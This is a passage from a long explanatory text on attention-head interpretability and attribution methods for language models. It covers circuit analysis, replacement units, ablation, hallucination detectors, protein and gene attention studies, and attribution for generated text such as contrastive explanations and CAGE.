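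This gave much smaller circuits on the task of picking the name that occurs only once than the group's previous method, which worked with scores and chose its candidates less precisely. In Gemma-2 2B, the average number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215. But the contributions are often hard to describe. Automatic descriptions passed a statistical test for 63% of them in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is also lenient, since a description only has to fit the strongest examples more often than it fits random text.

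### Is a head the right thing to explain?

Luger and colleagues see four obstacles to breaking attention into simple parts. Researchers don't know what the parts should look like, one head may do several jobs, several heads may share one job, and a single job may involve a matching rule too complicated to describe.

Some attention heads do several jobs. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a head that helps measure the width of a line also attends between the pieces of split words and years. Unlike a neuron, which always writes in one direction, a head can write the results of different jobs in different directions. Later layers can then tell the results apart without help from other heads.

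The evidence that several heads can share a job is less direct. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reproduce an attention layer with many small units, each of which could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each unit to one head, they needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same accuracy, and the units were harder to interpret. This suggests that some jobs are spread over several heads. But Luger and colleagues reported a year later that they still had no confirmed example of this from a real language model, so the result may partly reflect the replacement method.

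The complexity of a matching rule is easier to measure. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compared how queries relate to keys that share a chosen property and to keys that don't. The difference shows which directions the head uses to match that property. In Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, whose keys have 128 numbers, they found:

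| What the head matches | Directions needed |
|---|---|
| A category, such as fruit | 1 |
| The order in which objects and boxes appear | 2 or 3 |
| The identity of the object in a box | 9 or 10 |

For the boxes, exchanging both order and identity between two keys moved most of the attention from one box to the other, while exchanging random directions moved almost none. Exchanging the category directions moved only part of the attention, so the head must also use something else. These rules look small enough to understand, but the method finds only properties that someone thought to test, so it can't rule out that a head like the answer-selection head uses dozens of directions at once.

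### Looking for smaller units

If a head is the wrong unit, researchers can train a replacement with better ones. The main attempts differ in how much they explain about the attention weights:

| Method | Unit | Source of the attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoder | A learned feature of what the attention block writes | The original model |
| Multi-token transcoder | A learned feature that moves between positions | A fixed mix of the original heads |
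| Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) | A small head that writes in one direction | Its own queries and keys, shared within groups |

Attention-output autoencoders and multi-token transcoders can show more clearly what information attention moves between tokens, but they take the original attention weights as given. Jermyn and colleagues found a transcoder feature that attends to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. The examples show this pattern, but not how the model decides that an item is surprising.

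Lorsa comes closer to explaining the weights. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the 32 heads in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B with about 32,000 small Lorsa heads, of which 128 are active at each token. For the sum "36+62=", three of these heads together pick out the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and the third to a last digit of 6, 7 or 8, a combination that only 36 satisfies.

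In Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads were about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features. They did better in 6 of 24 comparisons, worse in 3 and about the same in the rest. But groups of heads have to share queries and keys, which have as many dimensions as those in the original model. Using fewer dimensions sharply reduced performance. Lorsa has therefore simplified what each head carries much more than how its attention weights are computed.

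Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of features, with one direction for the query and one for the key. They couldn't closely match the original patterns with a reasonable number of active pairs, and about a thousand pairs for copying repeated sequences accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. They suspect that such simple pairs may not be enough.

For now, the practical approach is to combine the methods. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone generate circuit graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with Lorsa heads as nodes. It also lists the feature pairs that contributed most to each head's attention.

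All three kinds of unit write in a single direction. Luger and colleagues point out that this splits a job such as copying any repeated word across many units, one for each kind of content, although it may be better seen as one job.

### Attention as a list of rules

Attribution on one prompt doesn't show what a head will do on another. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to turn feature pairs into general rules. In a typical rule, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English". They trained autoencoders on the output of every head in GPT-2 Small and used the rules to predict when each output feature would be active.

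About 100 rules of this kind were enough to describe most features well, although the fit was worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it compared texts where a feature was strongest with texts where it was absent. The rules also rely on one feature at each position being enough, but two pairs work together in the "Mary Sue" example.

Other features depended on certain words being absent from the text. One feature was active at the end of web addresses, where the head attends from "com" back to "://". If "twitter" also appeared in the text, it drew attention away from "://" and weakened the feature. A heat map would shade "twitter", so a reader might conclude that the word had supported the output when it had done the opposite. For features in the first layer, each added copy of a distracting word lowered the activity further.

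It isn't clear how common these rules are, because the paper puts them at over a quarter of features in one place, over a third in another and a majority elsewhere. Friedman and colleagues also found a few features that depend on how many times a word appears, which no single dark cell in an attention map can show. One of these features grows stronger as "games" is repeated.

### Connections that look meaningful but aren't

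Even when every feature has a clear label, a strong connection between two of them may be an accident. The strength of the connection, dᵢ · Wdⱼ in the score formula, is a fixed property of the model. The connections between a very large number of features have to fit into much smaller matrices, so they can't all vary independently, and some end up large for no useful reason. Researchers call these interference weights, though they are connections between features, not attention weights.

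In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) wrote out all 331 million connections between the tokens, positions, features and outputs of a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, including those between queries and keys. For each connection, they asked how much it changes the model's predictions and whether it makes them better or worse.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN", but the strongest direct connection from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output, but it can persist because other contributions usually outweigh it. Someone who read only the strongest connections would have to make up an explanation for this one.

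Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the prediction error by only about 0.01 nats, from a base of 3.38. But in a random sample, nearly half the connections were helpful on average, so even a tiny model has tens of millions left to examine. Turner and colleagues suspect that the solution is a better set of features rather than a better filter. Connections between queries and keys generally had less effect than those that lead directly to the output, but the mixture of helpful and harmful ones was similar.

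QK attribution avoids part of this problem because a pair contributes only when both features are present in the text. Part of the problem remains, since the connection to "utions" was active every time "IN" appeared. A large term in an attribution did raise the score, but the model may not rely on it to get the right answer. The same caution applies to the answer-selection head, because part of the evidence that it has a single job is which features end up close together after the key matrix is applied. The Sally and banana results are more secure because the researchers changed the features and the model's answers changed with them.

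## What can be learned from attention weights alone?

People can draw some conclusions from a model's attention weights even if they can't interpret its internal states. A few follow directly from the attention formula. Others come from observing an attention head across many texts, or from comparing the weights with facts that people can check without the model.

### What zero and high weights imply

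A head multiplies each value by its weight, so a weight of zero means that the head took nothing directly from that position. Information from that position can still arrive through another head that attends to it, or indirectly through a different position. In "The film dragged on", a head at "on" might give "film" no weight and still receive information about it from the state at "dragged", if an earlier layer copied it there.

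Attention weights are rarely exactly zero, because an ordinary softmax gives a zero only where the model masks a position, such as the later positions in a left-to-right model. At unmasked positions, even a tiny weight can determine the answer if the value vector is very large, as in one of the models that Pruthi and colleagues trained to hide their use of gender.

A high weight shows that the head had access to a state, but not that the answer depended on it. Suppose a head puts weight α on a position with value v. If it ignored that position and rescaled its other weights to sum to 1, it would output r instead. Then:

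output = αv + (1 − α)r

change if the head ignores the position = r − output = α(r − v)

If v is almost the same as r, the change is close to zero even when α is 0.9. This happens when other positions carry the same information. Even when the head's output does change, later layers may not use the difference.

### Heads with regular patterns

Attention weights from many texts can show what a head usually does. The best-known example is the induction head. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, an induction head attends from the second A back to B, which helps the model predict B again.

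Researchers can search for these heads without reading any internal states. Luger and colleagues compute an induction score, a head's average attention weight on all pairs of positions in ordinary text that fit this pattern. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.6-27B* page ranks that open model's heads by this score and by others, such as attention to the previous token.

The score finds only literal repetition. In the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Luger and colleagues found induction heads that match words across languages, words with opposite meanings, or the first item of one list with the first item of another. The score misses these heads because it compares tokens, while the heads match properties in the model's internal states. The attention pattern also doesn't prove that a head copies anything, since copying depends on the head's value vectors.

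Retrieval heads do a similar job over long distances. When a model answers from a long document, a retrieval head attends from the position where the model is about to write a word to that word's position in the document. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) lists induction and retrieval heads among the roles that researchers have found in several models.

### A head that stops at 1986

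A regular attention pattern can suggest the wrong rule. For example, one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku helps measure line width but also links the pieces of split words and years. In "1776", it attends from "776" to "1".

The model splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in this way, and the examples suggested that the head linked them all. Luger and colleagues then put each year in turn into the same prompt and found that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor QK attribution on single examples had revealed this limit, and the researchers don't explain it.

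The rule "attend from the last three digits of a year to the first" holds in most texts. A researcher could have found the exception only by choosing inputs to test the rule.

### Replacing heads with programs

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tested written rules on a large scale in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They gave a language model examples of a head's strongest attention weights and asked it to write a short Python function that predicts the weights. The function takes only the text as input, so if its predictions are accurate, it describes where the head attends without anyone having to interpret the model's internal states.

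They did this for all 1,664 heads in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, for about $150. They then picked the best program for each head from the whole collection, by how well its predicted weights overlapped with the real ones:

overlap = sum of the smaller of the two weights at each cell / sum of the larger

For GPT-2, the mean overlap was 69% according to the main text and 61% according to the appendix. For TinyLlama, the figures were 74% and 67%. Even the higher figures are easy to reach for some heads. For example, if a head puts 82% of its attention on the first token, a program that always attends to the first token scores 69%. Many GPT-2 heads attend mainly to the first token, and Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many of the high-scoring programs are simple.

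A stricter test is to run the model with programs in place of the learned attention patterns. Hayes and colleagues did this, starting with the heads that the programs matched best. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity on simple children's stories rose by as little as 16% on average. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, they could replace 30% to 40% of the heads without a significant loss.

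They conclude that programs can almost completely capture what those heads do. This is doubtful for two of the models. When they deleted the same heads instead, benchmark scores were nearly the same until about half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's were deleted. Over that range, the benchmarks can't show that the programs do what the heads did, because the scores depended little on those heads. Each benchmark also had only 200 questions, too few to detect a drop of a few points.

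The perplexity results are better evidence. In GPT-2 and Llama, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting the heads did, at every level tested. Programs from the wrong category were far worse than deletion, raising perplexity by more than 1,000% once they had replaced 5% to 10% of the heads. So the attention pattern matters in some heads, and a short program can reproduce enough of it to be useful.

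Even a program that perfectly reproduced a head's attention weights would describe only where the head attends. The values still come from the original model, so the information the head passes on is as hard to interpret as before.

### Blocking an edge or removing a head

A heat map may suggest that a model relied on a connection between two positions, often called an attention edge. Researchers can test this by blocking the edge. They set its attention score to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero and increases the other weights so that they still sum to one. They then run the rest of the model and see whether the answer changes.

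Here is the result for the head in the first worked example, "The film dragged", whose normal output is (1.69, 1.82):

| Position blocked | Weight before | Output after blocking | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.090 | (1.46, 2.00) | 0.29 |
| film | 0.665 | (1.08, 1.46) | 0.71 |
| dragged | 0.245 | (2.24, 1.76) | 0.55 |

"Film" has 2.7 times the weight of "dragged", but blocking it changes the output only 1.3 times as much.

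Blocking attention to a position can cause a large change even if that position held no useful content. If 90% of a head's attention goes to an attention sink with a value of zero, blocking the sink makes the head's output ten times larger, because the weights on the other positions are scaled up from a total of 10% to 100%. Researchers can avoid this by setting the sink's weight to zero without rescaling the others, but then the weights no longer sum to 1, which never happened during training.

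Blocking one edge in one head can also mislead, because it leaves every other route open. To cut all direct transfer between two positions, researchers have to block the edge in every head and layer, and even then the information may travel through a third position. If blocking has an effect in early layers but none in later ones, the information had probably already moved before the later layers.

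Removing a whole head is a broader test. The simplest way is to set its output to zero. As Kadem and Zheng explain, this can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so some researchers instead replace the output with its average over many texts. This keeps whatever the head adds to every text and removes only what varies from text to text.

Other heads complicate both tests. Suppose head A adds 2 to the score of the right answer, and head B adds the same amount only when A hasn't. Removing either head alone doesn't change the score, because the other still adds 2. The score falls only when both are removed, so someone who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

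Other heads seem to have compensated in the "Aunt Sally" experiment, where Kamath and colleagues needed fewer interventions once they had frozen the attention of the other heads. Researchers need to say whether they measured what a head normally contributes, by freezing the other heads, or whether the model can work without it, by leaving them free.

### Detecting unsupported answers

Attention can also serve as a statistical signal, with no claim about what any single weight means. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, used it to detect statements that a model makes up although it has the correct facts in a source text. They suspected that a model attends less to the source when it does this. For each head and each new token, they computed:

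lookback ratio = average weight on the source / (average weight on the source + average weight on the answer so far)

The lookback ratio uses per-token averages, so it depends on length. A head that gives 60% of its attention to a 900-token source and 40% to the first 100 tokens of the answer has a lookback ratio of only 0.14. The source side also includes the start of the prompt, so part of the ratio may reflect attention sinks.

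Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, which gives 1,024 ratios per token. Chuang and colleagues averaged them over a passage and trained a simple classifier to predict whether the passage was supported, using labels from GPT-4o. The table shows results after training on question answering. The scores are AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random supported passage above a random unsupported one, where 50 is guessing:

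| Detector | Marked passages, same task | Marked passages, summaries | Eight-token windows, same task | Eight-token windows, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 91.2 | 85.3 | 87.1 | 66.1 |
| States from layer 28 | 91.4 | 83.6 | 97.3 | 57.7 |

The ratios did about as well as a classifier given the full internal states, and better on a new task. But the results in the first two columns depend on someone having already marked where each supported or unsupported passage begins and ends. Those marks don't exist in real use, and without them accuracy on a new task was much lower.

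The detector was still useful for choosing between candidate continuations. When the model wrote eight at a time and kept the one the detector scored highest, the number of news summaries with unsupported content fell from 510 to 414 out of 1,000.

Later tests were less favourable. In *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) used training and test data that shared no text, and scored individual tokens. The lookback method reached 72 on question answering and 74 on summaries. Their own detector, CHARM, which learns from the whole network of attention between tokens, reached 75 on both. Attention alone was weaker on other kinds of error. On a test of gender bias, CHARM scored 70 with attention alone and 78 when it could also use the model's internal states.

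*Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) tested detectors on finding the exact unsupported words, and the lookback method scored lowest. Its F1 was at most 20.5 out of 100 on one task and close to zero on the other two, because it labelled almost everything as supported.

It is also unclear whether the useful signal measures attention to the source. *AggTruth* (2025) uses only the attention that the answer pays to the source, but the better detector in *Hallucinated Span Detection* uses only the attention within the answer. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) found heads in Llama-3.1 8B that attend more to the token just before when an answer is correct. This pattern doesn't depend on a source, so the attention may partly reflect how certain the model is.

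Moving a detector to a new model is another difficulty. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared lookback ratios in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same unsupported token, the ratios of heads in matching places had a correlation of only 0.04. They then trained detectors on five models and tested them on a sixth:

| Detector | Average AUROC on an unseen model |
|---|---|
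| Lookback ratios | 51.5 |
| Lookback ratios, with heads matched by behaviour | 57.1 |
| Probability of each token, without attention | 59.8 |
| LEMON, attention only | 65.6 |
| LEMON, attention and token probabilities | 69.4 |

LEMON is designed to give the same result however the heads within a layer are numbered. Its success suggests that different models share some warning signs in their attention, though a score of 65.6 still leaves many errors. Chuang and colleagues had moved their detector from a 7-billion to a 13-billion-parameter Llama model with moderate success, but they first fitted a map between the two models' heads.

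None of these detectors shows that a model made something up because it attended too little to the source. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, calls such signals "informative but correlational". Bouke instead tests directly whether each sentence depends on the source, by removing the source and measuring how much less likely the sentence becomes. This gave an AUROC of 72 to 75, but Bouke didn't run any attention-based detectors for comparison.

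### Protein contacts

In some fields, researchers can check attention patterns against experimental results. Protein language models read a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learn to fill in hidden letters. The protein folds, so amino acids far apart in the string can end up touching. Laboratories have measured these contacts for many proteins.

*BERTology Meets Biology* (2020) compared attention in five protein models, all trained without any structural data, with the pairs of amino acids that touch in the folded protein. In the best case, one head put 63.2% of its attention on pairs that touch, although only 1.3% of all pairs do. A later study, *Predicting RNA Structure Utilizing Attention from Pretrained Language Models*, reports up to 95.8% for a top head in the larger model ESM-2 3B.

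The usual way to turn attention into predictions is a small regression. As *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes it, the regression learns one coefficient β for each head from 20 proteins with known structures:

P(i and j touch) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + …))

Each a is one head's attention between positions i and j, averaged over both directions and corrected for positions that receive a lot of attention from all positions.

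Even the regression may be unnecessary. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) used 10 labelled proteins to choose the 10 best heads in ESM-2 650M, then averaged their attention. On 29 proteins unlikely to be in the model's training data, 45.9% of the top predictions for pairs far apart in the sequence were correct. A method that changes each amino acid in turn and measures the model's response scored 36.9% and needed thousands of times as many model runs for a protein of a few hundred amino acids.

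Both methods scored 30 to 36 points higher on the usual test proteins than on the new ones. Thorstenson attributes part of this gap to memorisation, though the new proteins may also be harder. The signal was much weaker in two models that read proteins from left to right. In the larger one, the average of the 10 heads got only 11.2% right on the usual test proteins.

Attention weights were enough to establish that certain heads indicate contacts, but these results don't show how the model finds the contacts. Many researchers assumed it uses the same clue as older statistical methods, which look for positions whose letters change together across related proteins.

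Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested this by swapping the names of the amino acids consistently in every sequence. The older methods don't depend on the names, so their predictions stayed the same. ESM-2 650M kept only 1.5% of its predicted contacts, but 65.5% when the swaps were only between chemically similar amino acids, so it evidently relies on which amino acids are present. Batra and Keluskar read the contacts mainly from the model's response to changed letters rather than from attention, but the accuracy of an attention map doesn't show whether the model relies on this information either.

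### Gene regulation

Attention in single-cell models has done worse in this kind of check. These models treat genes as tokens and learn from measurements of how active each gene is in millions of cells. Some researchers hoped that attention between two genes would show that one regulates the other.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, compared attention in the model Geneformer with experiments that turn one gene down and record which others change. For a line of leukaemia cells, these were the AUROC scores for predicting the affected genes:

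| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attention between the two genes | 0.704 |
| Correlation between the two genes' activity | 0.703 |
| How much the other gene's activity varies | 0.881 |

The last predictor doesn't use information about which gene the experiment turned down, yet it did much better. Adding attention weights to a few such simple facts about each gene didn't improve the prediction at all. In retinal cells, attention scored 0.748 and correlation scored 0.658, so attention does contain some extra information there, but variability alone scored 0.866.

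Kendiukhov also removed the heads whose attention best matched a database of known regulation. Removing the top 50 of 324 heads lowered the score only from 0.704 to 0.701, which wasn't statistically significant. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Kendiukhov concludes that the work is spread redundantly over the network.

The test may not support that. Its starting score of 0.704 is the same as the score for attention in layer 13. If the test uses attention from that layer, removing heads in layer 14 can't affect the score, and removing them did leave it exactly unchanged. The match with known regulation was also strongest in late layers, whereas random heads include early ones that layer 13 depends on, which could explain why removing random heads lowered the score more.

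The prediction results don't depend on this test. They show that an attention pattern can match a database better than chance and still add nothing to simple statistics, which is a warning for anyone who reads attention in a field where the answers are unknown. Reading the internal states didn't solve the problem either. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) split the states of Geneformer and a similar model into learned features and found a good deal of biology in them, but little about regulation.

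### Models with fewer attention layers

Attention weights cover less of the computation in models such as Kimi K3, which uses ordinary attention in only about a quarter of its layers. Qwen3.6-27B has a similar design. According to the model description in *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF*, a repackaged copy of the model, its 64 layers are arranged in groups of four, with three using Gated DeltaNet and one using gated attention. Gated DeltaNet, like Kimi K3's other layers, keeps a running memory instead of softmax weights. Neuronpedia therefore offers attention maps for only 16 of Qwen3.6-27B's layers, with 24 heads each.

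This weakens several of the conclusions above. Information could still pass between two positions through the running memory even if the attention weight between them were zero in all 384 of those heads, or if we blocked the attention edge in every head.

Attention to a state can safely be read as attention to a word only in the first layer, before any information has moved between words. This reading isn't safe anywhere in Qwen3.6-27B, because its first attention weights appear in the fourth layer, after three other layers have already moved information between words.

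## What is there to explain when the output is a generated text?

A classifier gives one output per text, so asking which words mattered means asking about that output. A language model writing a reply produces a new output at every token, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The model's own earlier words can therefore matter too, and asking what explains the reply can mean several things.

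### One reply, many predictions

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and a reply with tokens y₁ to y_T:

P(reply | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the log-probability of the reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, uses the example of a model that receives the prompt "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'" and replies "Le chien est noir." Suppose we delete one prompt word at a time, leave the French sentence as it is, and record how far the log-probability of each French word falls. With invented numbers, the result might be:

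| Deleted word | Le | chien | est | noir | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| dog | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| black | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The word "French" determines the language of the reply, but deleting it hardly affects "noir", because the preceding words, "Le chien est", are already in French. The instruction to write in French therefore looks almost irrelevant if we ask only about "noir", even though it matters nearly as much as "black" to the whole reply.

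### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen argues that importance scores for generated text mean nothing definite until we say which question they answer. An Attribution Contract does this by stating five choices:

1. The score: the number to explain, such as a token's probability, its log-probability or its logit (the raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities).
2. The conditioning: what stays fixed while the method measures importance.
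3. The output: one token, a passage or the whole reply.
4. The process: how the model generates text. Most models write token by token, but diffusion language models refine a whole text in stages, so we could also ask which stage settled on a word.
5. The eligible inputs: which tokens can receive importance.

For a model that writes token by token, three questions are especially common:

| Question | Output | What stays fixed | Eligible inputs |
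|---|---|---|---|
| Why this next token? | One token | Nothing | Prompt and reply so far |
| Which prompt words explain this token, given the reply so far? | One token | The reply so far | Prompt |
| Which prompt words explain this passage? | A passage | The passage | Prompt |

For "noir", most of the importance goes to "Le chien est" under the first question and to "black" under the second. Both answers are correct, because the French words help predict that an adjective comes next and "black" determines which adjective it is.

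The choice of score can substantially change which prompt tokens seem important. Nguyen ranked prompt tokens by their importance to an output token's logit and then to its log-probability, and the rank correlation was only 0.57. A prompt word that raises the logits of all French adjectives equally will raise the logit of "noir" without making it any more likely relative to "blanc".

### The model's own words

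To see how much importance falls on a model's own words, Nguyen gave 120 factual questions to OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, and explained each token of its answers with a gradient method called Integrated Gradients. Answers had at most 16 tokens. With every token eligible, the importance divided as follows:

| Part of the text | Share of importance |
|---|---|
| The model's own earlier tokens | 29% |
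| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt (general instructions to the model) | 10% |
| Formatting tokens of the chat template | 36% |

Much of the template's share went to the token that marks the start of the text, which acts as an attention sink.

A reader who sees more importance assigned to the answer so far than to the question might conclude that the question hardly mattered. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy, meaning that the reader has mistaken an answer to "why this next token?" for an answer to "which prompt words explain it?" The 29% shows that earlier tokens helped predict later ones, but those tokens may themselves have depended on the question.

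Hiding the model's own tokens on the heat map doesn't correct the error, because a prompt word can matter more or less once the words after it are certain. When Nguyen held the answer so far fixed and measured importance again, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed. The old and new rankings had a rank correlation of 0.63, and their top five tokens overlapped by only 56%.

The shares come from one method and very short answers, so they may be quite different for a long essay. The distinction still has practical consequences. Nguyen describes a developer whose model summarised a document and included a fact that isn't in it. The developer computes how important the words in the document and the summary so far were to the invented word, and finds that most of the importance falls on the preceding words of the summary. This suggests fixing how the model continues its own text, for instance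 how it chooses each next token.

If the developer instead holds the summary so far fixed and allows only the document to receive importance scores, the scores may identify a passage that misled the model. The developer would then correct or reword that passage. This hypothetical case shows why a map that gives the document little importance can't rule it out as the source of the error.

### Why this word rather than that one?

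A next token has to fit the grammar, topic and tone, so a single set of importance scores mixes the evidence for all three. Contrastive explanations separate this evidence by explaining why the model chose one token rather than a specific alternative. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues developed such explanations for text classifiers in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), and Yin and Neubig extended the idea to language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022).

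Their example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary explanation tends to highlight the last word, "from", because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing". This is true, but it would also be true of "crying" and "walking". The contrastive version subtracts whatever a word does for the alternative:

contrastive importance = fall in the chosen token's score − fall in the alternative's score

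Both falls come from deleting the same prompt word. These invented scores follow the pattern that Yin and Neubig describe:

| Deleted word | Fall for "barking" | Fall for "crying" | Fall for "walking" | "Barking" rather than "crying" | "Barking" rather than "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| dog | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| stop | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

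"Dog" explains why the model didn't choose "crying", and "stop" explains why it didn't choose "walking", since people usually want to stop something unpleasant.

Yin and Neubig tested the method on sentence pairs where grammar determines which word is relevant, such as "teenagers" for the choice between "themselves" and "herself". Contrastive scores usually identified the relevant word better than ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random numbers.

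The benefit to people was smaller. Ten graduate students had to guess which of two words GPT-2 had ranked higher. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient scores and 65.6% with contrastive ones. When GPT-2 had ranked the wrong word higher, they were right only about 52% of the time even with contrastive explanations, hardly better than chance.

Contrastive questions seem well suited to debugging, because a developer often knows what the model should have written. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies them to failures from standard benchmarks. In one case, the user asked Qwen3-0.6B for a travel itinerary without commas, and the model wrote a comma where "and" would have obeyed the instruction. Layer-wise relevance propagation showed that the word "commas" in the prompt did nothing to favour "and" in this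 model, but clearly favoured it in the larger Qwen3-4B.

But many failures don't come down to one wrong word. Depending on the benchmark, only 17% to 41% of failures met Tan and colleagues' two criteria: the model had clearly preferred the wrong token, and replacing it with the alternative put the model back on a correct path. Even among the failures that met both, many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained. In one, the model wrote a wrong digit while calculating a power, and knowing which prompt words favoured that digit does little to explain where the calculation went wrong.

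### Adding up influence through earlier tokens

In the translation example, the word "French" gets little credit for "noir" because its influence passes through "Le chien est". To recover it, we have to ask what those French words depended on. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, do this with a method called CAGE:

1. They apply an existing importance method to every part of the reply, scoring everything before it, in the prompt and the reply alike.
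2. They replace negative scores with zero and divide the rest by their total, so that the scores for each part sum to 1.
3. They take the part to be explained and pass its credit back. Any share that lands on an earlier part of the reply goes on to the sources of that part, until all the credit is on the prompt.

Suppose a prompt has two words, a and b. The first generated token attends to a with weight 0.9 and to b with weight 0.1. The second attends to a with weight 0.1, to b with weight 0.2 and to the first generated token with weight 0.7.

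| Influence on the second token | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Through the first generated token | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |
| Total | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The direct scores make b look twice as important as a. Once we include the route through the first token, a is almost three times as important as b.

For longer replies, we can put all the shares in a matrix A, with one row for each token and zeros in the rows for the prompt. The total influence is then:

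A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

A holds the direct influences, A² holds the indirect influences that pass through one generated token, A³ holds those that pass through two, and so on. The sum ends because a token can depend only on earlier ones.

The calculation resembles attention rollout, but it runs from token to token instead of from layer to layer. If the importance method deletes a prompt word and reruns the model on the same reply, the "direct" influence includes everything that the word changes in the internal states, even at generated tokens. The extra routes in CAGE cover only the influence that passes through the model's choice of words.

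### How much does CAGE help?

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual approach, which keeps only the direct scores on the prompt. They used five importance methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and scored whole sentences instead of tokens to save computation.

One test used arithmetic word problems padded with the sentence "Unrelated sentence." It measured coverage, the proportion of necessary sentences whose credit was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. For one method on Qwen 3 4B, coverage rose from 0.196 to 0.458.

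A serious weakness of this measure is that a method can score well by spreading credit evenly, without separating necessary sentences from unrelated ones. Suppose a problem has three necessary sentences and two unrelated ones. An equal share is a third, so a necessary sentence counts as covered if it gets between a sixth and a half of the credit. A method that gave all five sentences a fifth each would score a perfect 1. Passing credit back along many routes may well spread it more evenly, so some of the gain could come from this evenness alone.

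Cumulative deletion tests on the prompt sentences are better evidence. Walker and Ewetz report that CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons. The average improvement was 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on the other two tasks, which were answering questions that combine several facts and repeating facts from a list.

### What adding up paths assumes

Setting negative scores to zero removes any word that counted against the output. Walker and Ewetz accept this loss because negative scores made the totals unstable, with signs flipping from step to step and some values growing enormously. When they tried CAGE without its restrictions, deletion results generally got worse with one importance method. With another, they barely changed, and in one case they improved slightly when the scores didn't have to sum to 1.

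Because the scores sum to 1, CAGE attributes every token entirely to the text before it, even though some tokens depend mostly on what the model learned in training. For instance, "time" would follow "Once upon a" with nearly any prompt, but CAGE would still assign the prompt a total score of 1.

The most questionable assumption is that a token carries the influence of its sources to every later token in the same proportions. Suppose that in the small case above, a is "dozen", b is an instruction to write numbers as words, and the first generated token is "twelve". Its importance scores are 0.9 for "dozen", which supplies the number, and 0.1 for the instruction, which sets the format. If the second token depends on "twelve" only because it is a written-out number, the whole 0.7 should go to the instruction. The totals would then be 0.1 for a and 0.9 for b. CAGE ranks them in the opposite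 order because a single importance score can't show which property of "twelve" the model used.

Walker and Ewetz present CAGE as a simplified account of how influence spreads, not a description of the model's internal computation. That reading seems right, and CAGE still provides information that direct scores omit.

### Long written reasoning

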